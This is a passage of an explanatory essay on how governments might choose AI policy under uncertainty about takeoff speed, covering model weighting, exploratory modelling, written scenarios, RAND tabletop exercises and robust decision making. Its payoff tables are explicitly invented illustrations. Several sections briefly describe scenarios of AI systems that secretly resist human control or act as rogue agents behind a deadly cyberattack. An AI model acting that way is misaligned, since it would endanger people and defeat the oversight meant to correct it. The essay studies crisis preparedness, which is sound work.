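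*AI 2027*, which describes a very fast takeoff, did well by comparison. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

Forecasters erred in both directions. Some expected AI to score about 90 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software engineering problems, by the end of 2025. Scores fell short of that, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls slightly puzzling. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, which fits the view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan that institutions adapt slowly.

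This record is a good reason to trust AI experts over superforecasters on next year's benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence about which takeoff model is right. Benchmark scores and revenue up to autumn 2026 come from a period when people still directed AI research. The gradual and fast models can make the same predictions for that period and differ only about what follows. If both gave the same probability to recent progress, the formula multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights doesn't change.

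Many of the misses also have the same cause, so a dozen of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The record may still count against the bottleneck model, and a small drop in that model's weight can change the recommended policy. Suppose the models start with equal weights, and the gradual and fast models gave the same probability to recent progress. If the bottleneck model gave it less than 80 percent of that probability, its weight falls below 0.29 and Cap beats Prepare. The policy would then change even though the evidence doesn't help the government judge whether takeoff will be gradual or fast.

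But someone who expects bottlenecks can answer that they were never due this early, because companies are still buying more chips and the shortage begins when AI labour outgrows the chip supply. If so, recent progress was as likely under the bottleneck model as under its rivals, and the model should keep its weight in the average. Nobody can check this unless the model's supporters wrote down their probabilities beforehand.

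The weights could also come from expert opinion. Ord takes three 2023 forecasts, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace people in 99 percent of fully remote jobs. He thinks "you could do a lot worse" than mixing them. Ord says the two who disagreed most have since moved closer together, Kokotajlo to a later date and Erdil to an earlier one.

AI forecasters could soon replace the human experts who set the weights. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, so a government could get a set of weights in an afternoon. However, forecasting takeoff means estimating how fast AI will improve if it automates AI research, and Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

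### Overlapping models and missing ones

With equal weights, the recommendation depends on what counts as one model. Suppose another research group publishes a fast model with nearly the same assumptions as the existing one, so the government learns nothing new about AI. Each of the four models now gets a quarter of the weight, which gives fast takeoff a weight of 0.5, and Cap beats Prepare by 66.3 to 60. If the group publishes a second gradual model instead, the government again learns nothing new about AI, but Prepare beats Cap by 71.3 to 67.5.

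Yao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They drew numbers from a bell curve centred on 3.4 and averaged eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so none of the candidates was right. Then they added copies of the curve centred on 4, which raised that curve's total weight and made the predictions worse. If 15 observations averaged exactly 3.4, the curve centred on 3 would be about 4.5 times as probable as the curve centred on 4, so five copies of the worse curve would outweigh the better one.

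Takeoff models overlap a lot, since several share authors and most contain some version of Jones's equation. Models that share authors can still disagree, as when AI Futures Project replaced its model and its date for the automation of coding moved by several years. But if Jones's equation doesn't hold for research done by AI, most of the models will be wrong for the same reason. Statisticians can correct for overlap with a dilution prior, which gives less weight to models that are similar to each other, but somebody still has to judge how similar two takeoff models are.

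The choice of models can matter as much as their weights. Epoch AI reviewed older forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive and found that models of how AI develops gave earlier dates than models based on an outside view. One model of AI development, based on comparisons with biology, had a median of 2052. The median of one outside-view model was after 2100, so an average of the two depends mostly on who sets the weights.

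The models may also all be wrong. Yao and colleagues use a classification from the statisticians Bernardo and Smith. A problem is M-closed if the true model is in the set but nobody knows which one it is. It is M-complete if the true model is outside the set and analysts use the set anyway because it is easier to work with or explain. It is M-open if the true model is outside the set and nobody can write it down. Takeoff looks M-open, and some of the modellers describe their models as rough or incomplete.

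Bayesian model averaging suits M-closed problems. In the other two cases, as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to whichever wrong model is closest to the truth. For example, suppose one forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain every day, another gives 10 percent, and it actually rains on two days in three. After three days, two of them wet, averaging gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.9. After 30 days, the odds in that forecaster's favour are about 3.5 billion to one, and the averaged forecast is 90 percent. More data will not bring it closer to the true figure of 67 percent.

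Yao and colleagues recommend a different way of setting the weights, called stacking. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model assigns to the missing observation. After doing this for every observation, the analyst chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the highest average log probability. In the rain example, stacking gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.71 and the second 0.29. The combined forecast is 67 percent, and it stays there as more days pass. Including copies of a model doesn't change the combined forecast either, because the copies add nothing new.

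But stacking needs data, and Yao and colleagues found it unstable in small samples. Their approximation was poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. By that rule, METR's simple model, with 8 parameters, would need 40 observations, and the AI Futures Model, with 33, would need 165. Whitfill and Wu had 27 when they estimated how easily labour replaces compute. All of those observations would also come from before AI automated AI research, so stacking would give the most weight to the models that best describe the present.

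Where possible, Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the others as special cases. This is fairly easy for takeoff because Jones's equation combined with the CES function already covers all three futures, depending on the values of p and r. The government would then need probabilities for those values instead of weights for the three models, and experts would disagree about the probabilities.

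### Can a government refuse to give weights?

A Bayesian would say that a government can't avoid putting weights on the models, even if it would prefer not to, because any policy it chooses is best only under certain weights. In the decision table, Proceed is best only if the bottleneck model's weight exceeds the gradual model's by at least 3.5 times the fast model's weight. If the fast model has a weight of 0.1, the bottleneck model needs at least 0.625. A government that lets companies proceed because the experts disagree is therefore acting as if it were fairly confident in the bottleneck model. If it wrote down its weights, other people could at least argue with them.

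Waiting for better evidence also implies weights. Ord expects the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive to last until it is upon us, when only the most knee-jerk responses will still be possible. Ord also imagines a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The experts' view doesn't justify ignoring the 20 percent chance.

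I find no good answer to this when a government makes a single choice, although the choice reveals only a range of weights.

 Prepare, for example, is best for any fast weight up to 0.37 if the other two models share the rest equally.

A series of choices is harder to explain with weights. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, a bag holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. They prefer bets whose odds they know, and no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

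Economists disagree about whether that preference is reasonable or a mistake. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the literature on beliefs that a single Bayesian prior cannot express.

### Penalising disagreement between models

Plain averaging treats a weight of one third on a disputed takeoff model like a one-in-three chance in a fair lottery. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights but allow more caution about guesses than about known odds. They imagine someone whose best guess is that one expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed. The person has much less evidence for that guess than for a 20 percent chance in a lottery, so they might want to be more careful with it.

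For the decision table, their rule is:

V = the sum of μ(M) × φ(payoff under M) over all the models

μ(M) is the weight of model M, and φ is a function that converts payoffs before the averaging. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as plain averaging. If φ is concave, so that each extra point of payoff adds less than the one before, a policy loses value when its payoff varies between models. Klibanoff and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion. In the extreme case of infinite aversion, only the worst model counts.

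The square root is a simple concave function. Cap's payoffs of 65, 70 and 65 have square roots that average 8.16, and squaring that gives 66.6. This is Cap's certainty equivalent, the payoff that would be just as good if the government received it under every model. The next table compares the results, with equal weights wherever weights matter.

| Policy | Plain average | Certainty equivalent with square roots | Worst payoff |
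|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 56.7 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Prepare | 68.3 | 65.9 | 35 |
| Cap | 66.7 | 66.6 | 65 |
| Halt | 48.3 | 46.5 | 30 |

Cap now beats Prepare. Cap loses almost nothing because its payoffs are all similar, while Prepare loses more because its payoff in a fast takeoff is only 35. The weight on a fast takeoff above which Cap beats Prepare falls from 0.37 to 0.32, just below one third.

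The government still needs weights, and it now has to choose φ as well. Square roots are a fairly extreme choice. If a policy scores 100 under one model and 0 under another, and both models are equally likely, square roots make it worth only 25. The ranking they produce also depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 100 points to every payoff in the table changes nothing real, but it puts Prepare back in the lead.

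Klibanoff and colleagues also describe an exponential form of φ, which avoids the problem with the starting point because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the ranking. With this form, Cap overtakes Prepare once the government values an even split between 0 and 100 at less than about 43. A government that simply averages would value it at 50. Mild caution is enough to favor Cap, mainly because the two policies started less than two points apart.

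## How can many modelled futures be used without giving them probabilities?

A government that distrusts every set of probabilities assigned to the possible futures can still learn from takeoff models by running them thousands of times under different assumptions. It tests each policy in each modelled future and looks for what the failures have in common. With this method, called exploratory modelling, the government can identify the conditions under which a policy would fail without first agreeing on how likely those conditions are.

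Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for policies whose effects last for decades. They think any small set of stories about the long-term future is "bound to be wrong", so they recommend generating a large set of futures, called an ensemble, by varying model structures and parameters. An ensemble might hold hundreds or millions of futures, and ideally one of them will resemble what happens closely enough to be useful for planning.

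### Building the ensemble

The analyst starts by listing the policies to test, the uncertainties the government can't control, the measures of success and the equations that connect them. In the takeoff example, the policies are Proceed, Prepare, Cap and Halt, and the measure is the payoff. The uncertainties include p, which sets how easily AI labour can replace compute, and r, the return to research effort.

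When experts disagree about an equation, the analyst keeps every version. AI research might be continuous or come in generations, as Ord argues. The return to research might stay constant or fall as software nears its limits, and human review might or might not slow the work. Combining these options gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 model structures. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes this approach to climate policy. It combines rival versions of the parts of climate-economy models and varies the numbers inside each part.

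Next, the analyst chooses a range for every parameter. For r, this could be Davidson and Houlden's 0.4 to 3.6. Trying every combination of values soon becomes impossible. With the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, even two values each would make about 8.6 billion futures.

Latin hypercube sampling covers each parameter's range well with far fewer futures than testing every combination would require. To draw ten futures, the analyst divides each parameter's range into ten equal slices, picks one value from each slice, then shuffles each parameter's ten values and assigns one to each future. The ten futures therefore use every slice of every range exactly once. With ten purely random draws, between three and four of a range's ten slices would typically stay empty. The method doesn't guarantee that every combination of high and low values appears, which is one reason to draw thousands of futures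 rather than ten.

Finally, the analyst runs every policy in every future and records the inputs and the payoff. A thousand sets of parameter values in each of the eight structures make 8,000 futures, and four policies make 32,000 runs. A table with 32,000 rows is too long to read through, so the analyst needs a way to summarise it.

### Finding where a policy fails

Scenario discovery means searching an ensemble of modelled futures for the conditions under which a policy fails. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes the purpose as letting decision makers hedge against those conditions.

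Suppose the government tests Prepare in 1,000 futures that differ only in p, from −1 to 0.5, and in how long the government takes to act on a warning, from 0 to 30 months. A payoff below 50 counts as a failure. The next table gives the number of failures among the 40 futures in each cell. I made these numbers up, like those in the decision table.

| Response time | p from −1 to −0.7 | −0.7 to −0.4 | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
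|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–6 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6–12 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 12–18 months | 0 | 0 | 4 | 28 | 34 |
| 18–24 months | 0 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| 24–30 months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 36 | 40 |

An analyst can find the failures by eye when there are two parameters, but needs an algorithm when there are 33. The usual choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which starts with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a slice off either end of each parameter's range, makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining futures, and repeats the process on the smaller box.

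Two numbers describe how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. A perfect box would score 100 percent on both. PRIM makes these cuts in the example:

| Slice removed | Futures left | Failures left | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 25% |
| p below −0.7 | 800 | 248 | 99% | 31% |
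| p from −0.7 to −0.4 | 600 | 242 | 97% | 40% |
| p from −0.4 to −0.1 | 400 | 224 | 90% | 56% |
| Response within 6 months | 320 | 220 | 88% | 69% |
| Response in 6–12 months | 240 | 208 | 83% | 87% |
| p from −0.1 to 0.2 | 120 | 112 | 45% | 93% |

A sensible analyst would undo the last cut, which adds 6 or 7 points of density but discards nearly half the failures in the box. The remaining box contains the futures in which AI labour can readily replace compute and the government takes more than a year to respond, and Prepare usually fails in them. It rarely fails when only one of these conditions holds. Prepare fails in 10 percent of the futures with high substitutability and a quick response, and in 7 percent of those with low substitutability and a slow one. The government can't change substitutability (p), but it may be able to respond faster.

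PRIM usually removes thinner slices than in this example, which is why its name includes the word "patient". EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* removes a tenth of the data at a time from a set of 882 futures, 89 of which are of interest. The first box has a density of 100 percent but a coverage of only 51 percent, and describing it takes limits on six parameters. An official might struggle to remember six conditions, so analysts often accept a lower density in exchange for a simpler box. Another algorithm, CART, often scores better on coverage and density. But according to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), analysts tend to find PRIM more useful for policy, because CART often needs too many separate regions to describe the failures.

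Analysts can also vary the policy itself. In CEVE 421/521's *Lab 8* (2026), engineering students sample policy choices for Dutch dikes along with uncertain climate parameters, then use PRIM to find which combinations are expensive. A government modelling AI takeoff could vary the number of its AI evaluators in the same way.

### Britain's five written scenarios

Most governments that plan for AI use a few written scenarios. Canada's *Foresight on AI* (Policy Horizons, February 2026) presents four, and Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 15 June 2026) presents five.

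The British method dates from 2023, when officials and experts picked the five uncertainties that mattered most for AI: capability, access to models, security, adoption and global cooperation. They described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, officials rewrote the scenarios with new evidence and added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty.

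AI progress slows after 2028 in two of the new scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and continues at about its present rate in two others, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In the fifth, Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It wants departments to test their policies against all five, plan for contingencies and question their assumptions. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

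A written scenario can include things that no takeoff model contains. In Take-Off, the US government controls the leading systems and gives close allies limited access several months later. An official testing Prepare against this story would soon ask what British evaluators could evaluate during those months. The lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) quotes Bryant and Lempert's view that stories also capture decision makers' imaginations and make inconvenient futures easier to consider. According to *WhatIf* (2026), computer tools for exploring scenarios have often gone unused because they don't match how experts reason.

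But a story changes many things at once. Take-Off combines fast progress with an arms race, mass unemployment and AI systems that secretly resist human control. If a policy fails in it, officials can't tell whether it failed because progress was fast or because the AI systems resisted control. An ensemble can vary each of these factors separately. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project's successor to *AI 2027*, changes only two main assumptions because changing too many at once "would muddy the analysis".

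Five scenarios also leave out many possible futures. The Government Office for Science scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be adopted more widely, although it acknowledges that this may be wrong. As a result, none of the five combines a fast takeoff inside the laboratories with slow adoption outside them, which some experts find especially worrying. A department could test a policy against all five scenarios without considering that combination.

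The two methods can work together. In *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, Lempert (2012) says scenarios should be concise summaries of a policy's weaknesses. An analyst could use the ensemble to find the box in which Prepare fails, then ask a good writer to describe what life would be like under those conditions.

### RAND's Day After exercises

In its "Day After" exercises, RAND gives people written scenarios and asks them to respond. RAND used the exercises for nuclear proliferation before its *Strategic Information Warfare* applied them to an imagined conflict with Iran, in six runs in 1995. The current series is about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence. According to Girven, who works on the exercises, RAND had run it 52 times with nine scenarios by autumn 2025.

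*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises for ten to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. In these runs, the players acted as senior US officials advising the president. They discussed a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then received worse news and discussed it again, while notetakers recorded what the players wanted to know and what they wished they had. The crisis was a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

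Across four runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if it was China, but to work with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. They had no quick way to trace the attack, didn't know which systems to shut down first, and had no plan for doing so with the companies that owned them. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

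Players in other scenarios had similar trouble. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which a US company claimed to have built artificial general intelligence. Players had to judge whether the claim was true, and their estimates of how much time they had depended on how they defined the term. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in ten exercises about an AI-designed virus most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes using the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating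 whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

The exercises have since become more common. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies are making their own "day after" plans, including for a public revolt against AI.

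A modeller can treat the government's response time as a single number, as I did in the example. The exercises help explain why that number might be large: officials may have to find out what happened, decide whether it counts as a crisis and work out whom to call. The exercises can't measure the delay, because a two-hour discussion is little guide to how many months a real government would take. The players' wish lists are also weaker evidence than they look. Of the 50 players in the four cyberattack runs, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials, and nobody has yet shown that the missing capabilities would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with some of those capabilities supplied, which would be a much better test.

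Governments could use a set of scenarios to decide which capabilities to build without giving the scenarios probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes starting from a broad set of scenarios and listing the capabilities each would require. Since no government could afford all of these capabilities, governments would favour those that are useful in many scenarios, along with cheap protection against the worst scenarios.

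### Shared errors and hidden judgements

An ensemble of 8,000 futures can't correct an error that all its models share, such as a flaw in Jones's equation, and neither can an average. More samples only add futures within the range of assumptions the analyst has already made. A commenter on *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* expects AI to find improvements that estimates based on human research would miss. If so, the modelled progress could be too slow in every future. Sarma and colleagues think forecasters rely on too narrow a set of methods. They want historians of technology and econometricians to contribute, and independent teams to challenge the core assumptions of takeoff models, as happens with climate models.

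Exploratory modelling is less affected by near-copies of a model than averaging is. Adding a second fast model can change the policy that an equal-weight average recommends. In an ensemble, it only adds more failures in roughly the same place, so the description of where Prepare fails hardly changes. An analyst can also include a crude model that few people believe, without having to decide first how much weight it deserves. Neither advantage helps if nobody has thought of the right model.

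The ranges are judgements too. Prepare fails in 25 percent of the futures in the example. If the analyst had assumed that the government always responds within a year, it would fail in 4 percent, and the box would disappear. If the analyst had instead left out every value of p below −0.1, it would fail in 56 percent. An agency could make its policy look safe by choosing the ranges.

Ranges can also become outdated. At the lowest capability score in the British scenarios, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. About three months after the scenarios came out, AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Choosing which scenarios to include involves similar judgements. The Government Office for Science's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately left out any largely benign future. Officials added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026, partly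 for balance.

Even when everyone accepts the ranges, the share of futures in which a policy fails is not the probability that it will fail, because the share depends on how the futures are sampled. Suppose an analyst samples p evenly between −1 and 0.5. Labour and compute are substitutes when p is above zero, which happens in a third of these futures. Another analyst might instead sample the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−p), evenly over the same range, where it runs from 0.5 to 2. Labour and compute are then substitutes in two thirds of the futures, even though both analysts use the same model and limits and have the same information about AI.

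In a discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, one defender of the approach called the objection that the choice of futures is arbitrary "a justified one", and agreed that wildly unrealistic worst cases do more harm than good. But the defender argued that analysts have methods for choosing scenarios, and that using them with some judgement still beats the default. The ranges are at least written down, so a critic can widen them and rerun the models. Wide ranges are also safer than narrow ones, because analysts can later discard futures that prove implausible but can't find failures in futures they never ran.

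The sampling also has less effect on where the failures occur than on how many there are. In each of the six cells inside the box, Prepare fails in at least 28 of the 40 futures, so the density stays between 70 and 100 percent however the government weights those cells. Coverage is less stable because it also depends on how many failures the analyst samples outside the box.

Sarma and colleagues compare this kind of planning to defence. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be terrible. That is a good argument for having a plan, but a weaker one for a policy such as Cap, under which the government gives up real benefits if takeoff turns out to be slow. Probabilities matter again when choosing such a policy, though rough ones may be enough. Two officials who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 45 and 80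 percent disagree a great deal about AI, but Cap has a higher average payoff than Prepare on both estimates, because it overtakes Prepare at about 37 percent.

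## How does robust decision making choose a policy?

A government that knows where each of its policies fails still has to choose one or design a better one. In robust decision making (RDM), it does this by testing its policies against a set of possible futures, finding where they fail, revising them and looking at the trade-offs that remain. The government needs no probabilities until the end, when it can ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to change its choice.

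Lempert and colleagues set out the procedure in the same 2003 book in which they recommended large ensembles. They thought that well-known failures of prediction, such as the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and the unexpected end of the Cold War, had put people off analysing the long term. They proposed asking which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of asking what will happen. Robust policies, in their sense, "perform reasonably well compared to the alternatives" across many futures, judged by the values of everyone involved in the decision.

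### The RDM cycle

An RDM study starts with the same four groups of information as an ensemble. Analysts call them XLRM.

| Group | What it contains | Takeoff example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous uncertainties (X) | Things the government can't control | How easily AI labour replaces compute, and the return to research effort |
| Policy levers (L) | Things the government can do | Proceed, Prepare, Cap and Halt, with settings such as the level of the cap |
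| Relationships (R) | Equations that link the first two groups to results | The takeoff models, and the effects of each policy |
| Measures (M) | Ways of judging the results | The payoff, or separate scores for safety and economic benefit |

For AI, the relationships are the hardest group to fill in. Most takeoff models calculate how fast AI improves, but not what a cap or a team of evaluators would change. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that an official who hears a forecast that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. The decision table avoids this difficulty only because its payoffs are made up.

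The analyst then uses scenario discovery to find where each policy fails. Prepare failed when AI labour could easily replace compute and the government responded slowly. In RDM, the government tries to repair a policy before dropping it. Suppose it agrees emergency procedures with AI companies in advance and rehearses them, so that it can respond within months. This version might score 85 with bottlenecks, 75 in a gradual takeoff and 55 in a fast one. The rehearsals lower the score by 5 points in the two slower futures and raise it by 20 in the fast one. The new policy's largest regret is 20, compared with 40 for the original and 35 for Cap. The analyst would then test it again, because a repaired policy can fail in new ways. For example, the companies might not follow the procedures in a real emergency.

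Lempert and colleagues demonstrated several rounds of this process on sustainable development. RAND experts stood in for people with different views on the environment. The analysts used four measures of success, including an index of human development in rich countries and a greener index for the whole world. They first tried fixed strategies, such as staying the course or making a crash effort, and found that none was robust. They then tried near-term environmental milestones and looked for the future in which one of these, No Increase, did worst. The strategy they settled on, Safety Valve, relaxes the milestone if meeting it costs too much. They also looked for the future in which Safety Valve did worst, and tested the strategy against a range of surprises.

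Computers do much of the searching because people are good at "neglecting inconvenient facts", as Lempert and colleagues put it. A program can search thousands of futures for counterexamples to a policy that everyone involved likes. People are still better at inventing new policies to try.

Even the best policy usually fails in some futures. Lempert and colleagues took the futures in which Safety Valve did worst and compared its expected regret with that of the best alternative. A government could compare Cap and Prepare in a similar way, by asking whether the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 37 percent, the point above which Cap does better than Prepare on average.

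### Three ways to rank the policies

A government using RDM still has to choose a rule for ranking policies. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over all futures is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage described this rule in 1951, long before RDM. The government could instead choose the policy with the smallest mean regret, or the one that meets some standard in the largest share of futures. The next table applies all three rules to the decision table, with two versions of the standard.

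| Policy | Largest regret | Mean regret | Futures with at least 60 | Futures with at least 70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 75 | 28.3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Prepare | 40 | 16.7 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Cap | 35 | 18.3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Halt | 70 | 36.7 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Cap is the best policy under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 35. It falls 35 points short of the best policy if bottlenecks would have slowed AI anyway, while Prepare falls 40 points short in a fast takeoff. The five-point difference is small, especially on an invented scale. Cap is also the only policy that scores at least 60 under all three models.

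Prepare has the smallest mean regret because it has the highest average payoff. A government that knew the right model would average 85, and each policy's mean regret is 85 minus its own average payoff, so ranking policies by mean regret gives the same order as ranking them by average payoff. A government that uses mean regret has therefore gone back to averaging the models with equal weights. In a larger ensemble, the weight on each part depends on how many futures the analyst drew from that part.

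The third rule also depends on how the analyst drew the futures, and the government has to justify its standard. If it asks for 70 points instead of 60, Cap passes in only one future and both Proceed and Prepare do better. Some industries can defend their standards by pointing to harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing shouldn't exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and these don't express how likely or severe the harm would be. A government would have to choose its own standard for a takeoff study, and whoever chose it would have a large influence on the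 result.

Adding a copy of a model doesn't affect minimax regret, because every policy's largest regret stays the same. But a single strange future can decide the outcome. Suppose that in one of 8,000 futures, a cap drives AI development to a country without safeguards. Prepare is the best policy in that future with a score of 50, while Cap scores 5. Cap's largest regret rises to 45, and the government chooses Prepare, even if Cap does well in the other 7,999 futures. Analysts can reduce this sensitivity by ignoring the worst 5 or 10 percent of futures for each policy, but then the result again depends on how the futures were sampled.

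### An option that nobody would choose

Minimax regret also faces a more basic objection. Suppose an adviser adds a fifth policy, Race, under which the government pays companies to develop AI as fast as they can and removes every safety rule. It scores 120 if bottlenecks dominate, because the extra effort produces some useful technology, and 0 in the other two futures. Race now has the highest payoff in the bottleneck column, so the government has to recalculate the regrets there.

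| Policy | Bottleneck | Gradual | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 20 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Prepare | 30 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Cap | 55 | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| Halt | 90 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Race | 0 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

Adding Race raises Cap's largest regret from 35 to 55, so the government now chooses Prepare. It has learned nothing new about AI, and the payoffs of Cap and Prepare haven't changed. Its choice between them has changed because of an option it would not choose under this rule. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

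An adviser who dislikes regulation could exploit this. If Race scored 170 instead of 120 with bottlenecks, Proceed's largest regret would be 75 and Prepare's would be 80. The government would then choose Proceed, which scores 0 in a fast takeoff.

Removing an option can have the same effect. Halt is the policy in the table that a government is least likely to be able to carry out, since other countries would have to stop too. If the government removes Halt, the best payoff in a fast takeoff is Cap's 65. Prepare's largest regret falls to 30 while Cap's stays at 35, so Prepare wins. The original case for Cap therefore depends on a halt being possible, even though the government never chooses to halt.

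It is sometimes reasonable for the choice to depend on which other options are available. If the government really could have had 120 points by racing, choosing Cap would have meant giving up more points than the first table showed, and someone who cares about missed opportunities should take that into account. This dependence is much less reasonable when the other option isn't feasible, or when the people choosing would have rejected it whatever the regrets were.

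Defenders of RDM can answer that revising the menu is part of the procedure. Officials would ask the adviser which companies would receive the money and which rules would be dropped, and they could publish the results with and without Race. This works well against options added to distort the result. Halt is a harder case, because well-informed people disagree about whether it could work. The government can treat that disagreement as another uncertainty and test its policies in futures where a halt would work and futures where it would not. Prepare's largest regret is then 40 again, from the fast takeoff that a halt could have prevented, and Cap wins.

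The government can also use several rules together. Adding Race raises every original policy's mean regret by 6.7 points and leaves their order unchanged. Cap is still the only policy to score at least 60 in all three futures. If an option changes the result under one rule but not the others, officials should look closely at that option before changing their policy.

Officials can then use the rankings to inform discussion. Compared with Cap, Prepare gains 25 points if bottlenecks dominate and 10 in a gradual takeoff, but loses 30 in a fast one. An official can weigh those numbers without accepting any of the rules, and can explain the decision to people who would have made a different one. This is a good defence of RDM, but it means accepting that minimax regret can't justify a policy by itself. If a government says it chose Cap because Cap's largest regret was smaller than any other policy's,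 people should ask which other policies it considered.

### Searching for policies with several objectives

In basic RDM, people propose policies and a computer tests them. People may miss good combinations of settings, especially when each policy has a dozen of them. In many-objective robust decision making, an algorithm also proposes policies. The method keeps objectives such as safety and economic benefit separate instead of adding them into one payoff.

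The algorithm usually imitates evolution. It starts with a random set of policies, then repeatedly keeps those with the best trade-offs and combines and alters them to make new ones. It ends with a set of Pareto-optimal policies, which means that for each one, no other policy in the search is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The analyst then tests this set over the whole ensemble, as in ordinary RDM.

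Keeping the objectives separate can show why people disagree. Cap's payoff of 65 in the future with bottlenecks might be the average of 95 for safety and 35 for economic benefit, and Prepare's 90 might be the average of 85 for safety and 95 for economic benefit. An official would have to give safety more than six sevenths of the weight to prefer Cap in that future. The payoffs in the original table weight safety and economic benefit equally, but the table doesn't show this.

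The basic version searches for policies in one reference future, so all of its candidates may be designed for a future that doesn't happen. Multi-scenario versions repeat the search in several futures, including some in which earlier candidates failed. Many-objective robust optimisation scores every candidate in a set of futures during the search. This takes more computation, and the analyst has to choose a measure of robustness before seeing any results.

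These methods could help with AI, where a single policy might combine evaluation staff, reporting rules, security requirements and a limit on compute. But they also make some of RDM's problems worse. If a mistake in the model makes a bad policy look good, an algorithm that tries thousands of policies is likely to find that policy. The search also adds many options to the list, and under minimax regret, even options nobody wants can affect which policy is chosen.

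### Proposals to use RDM for AI

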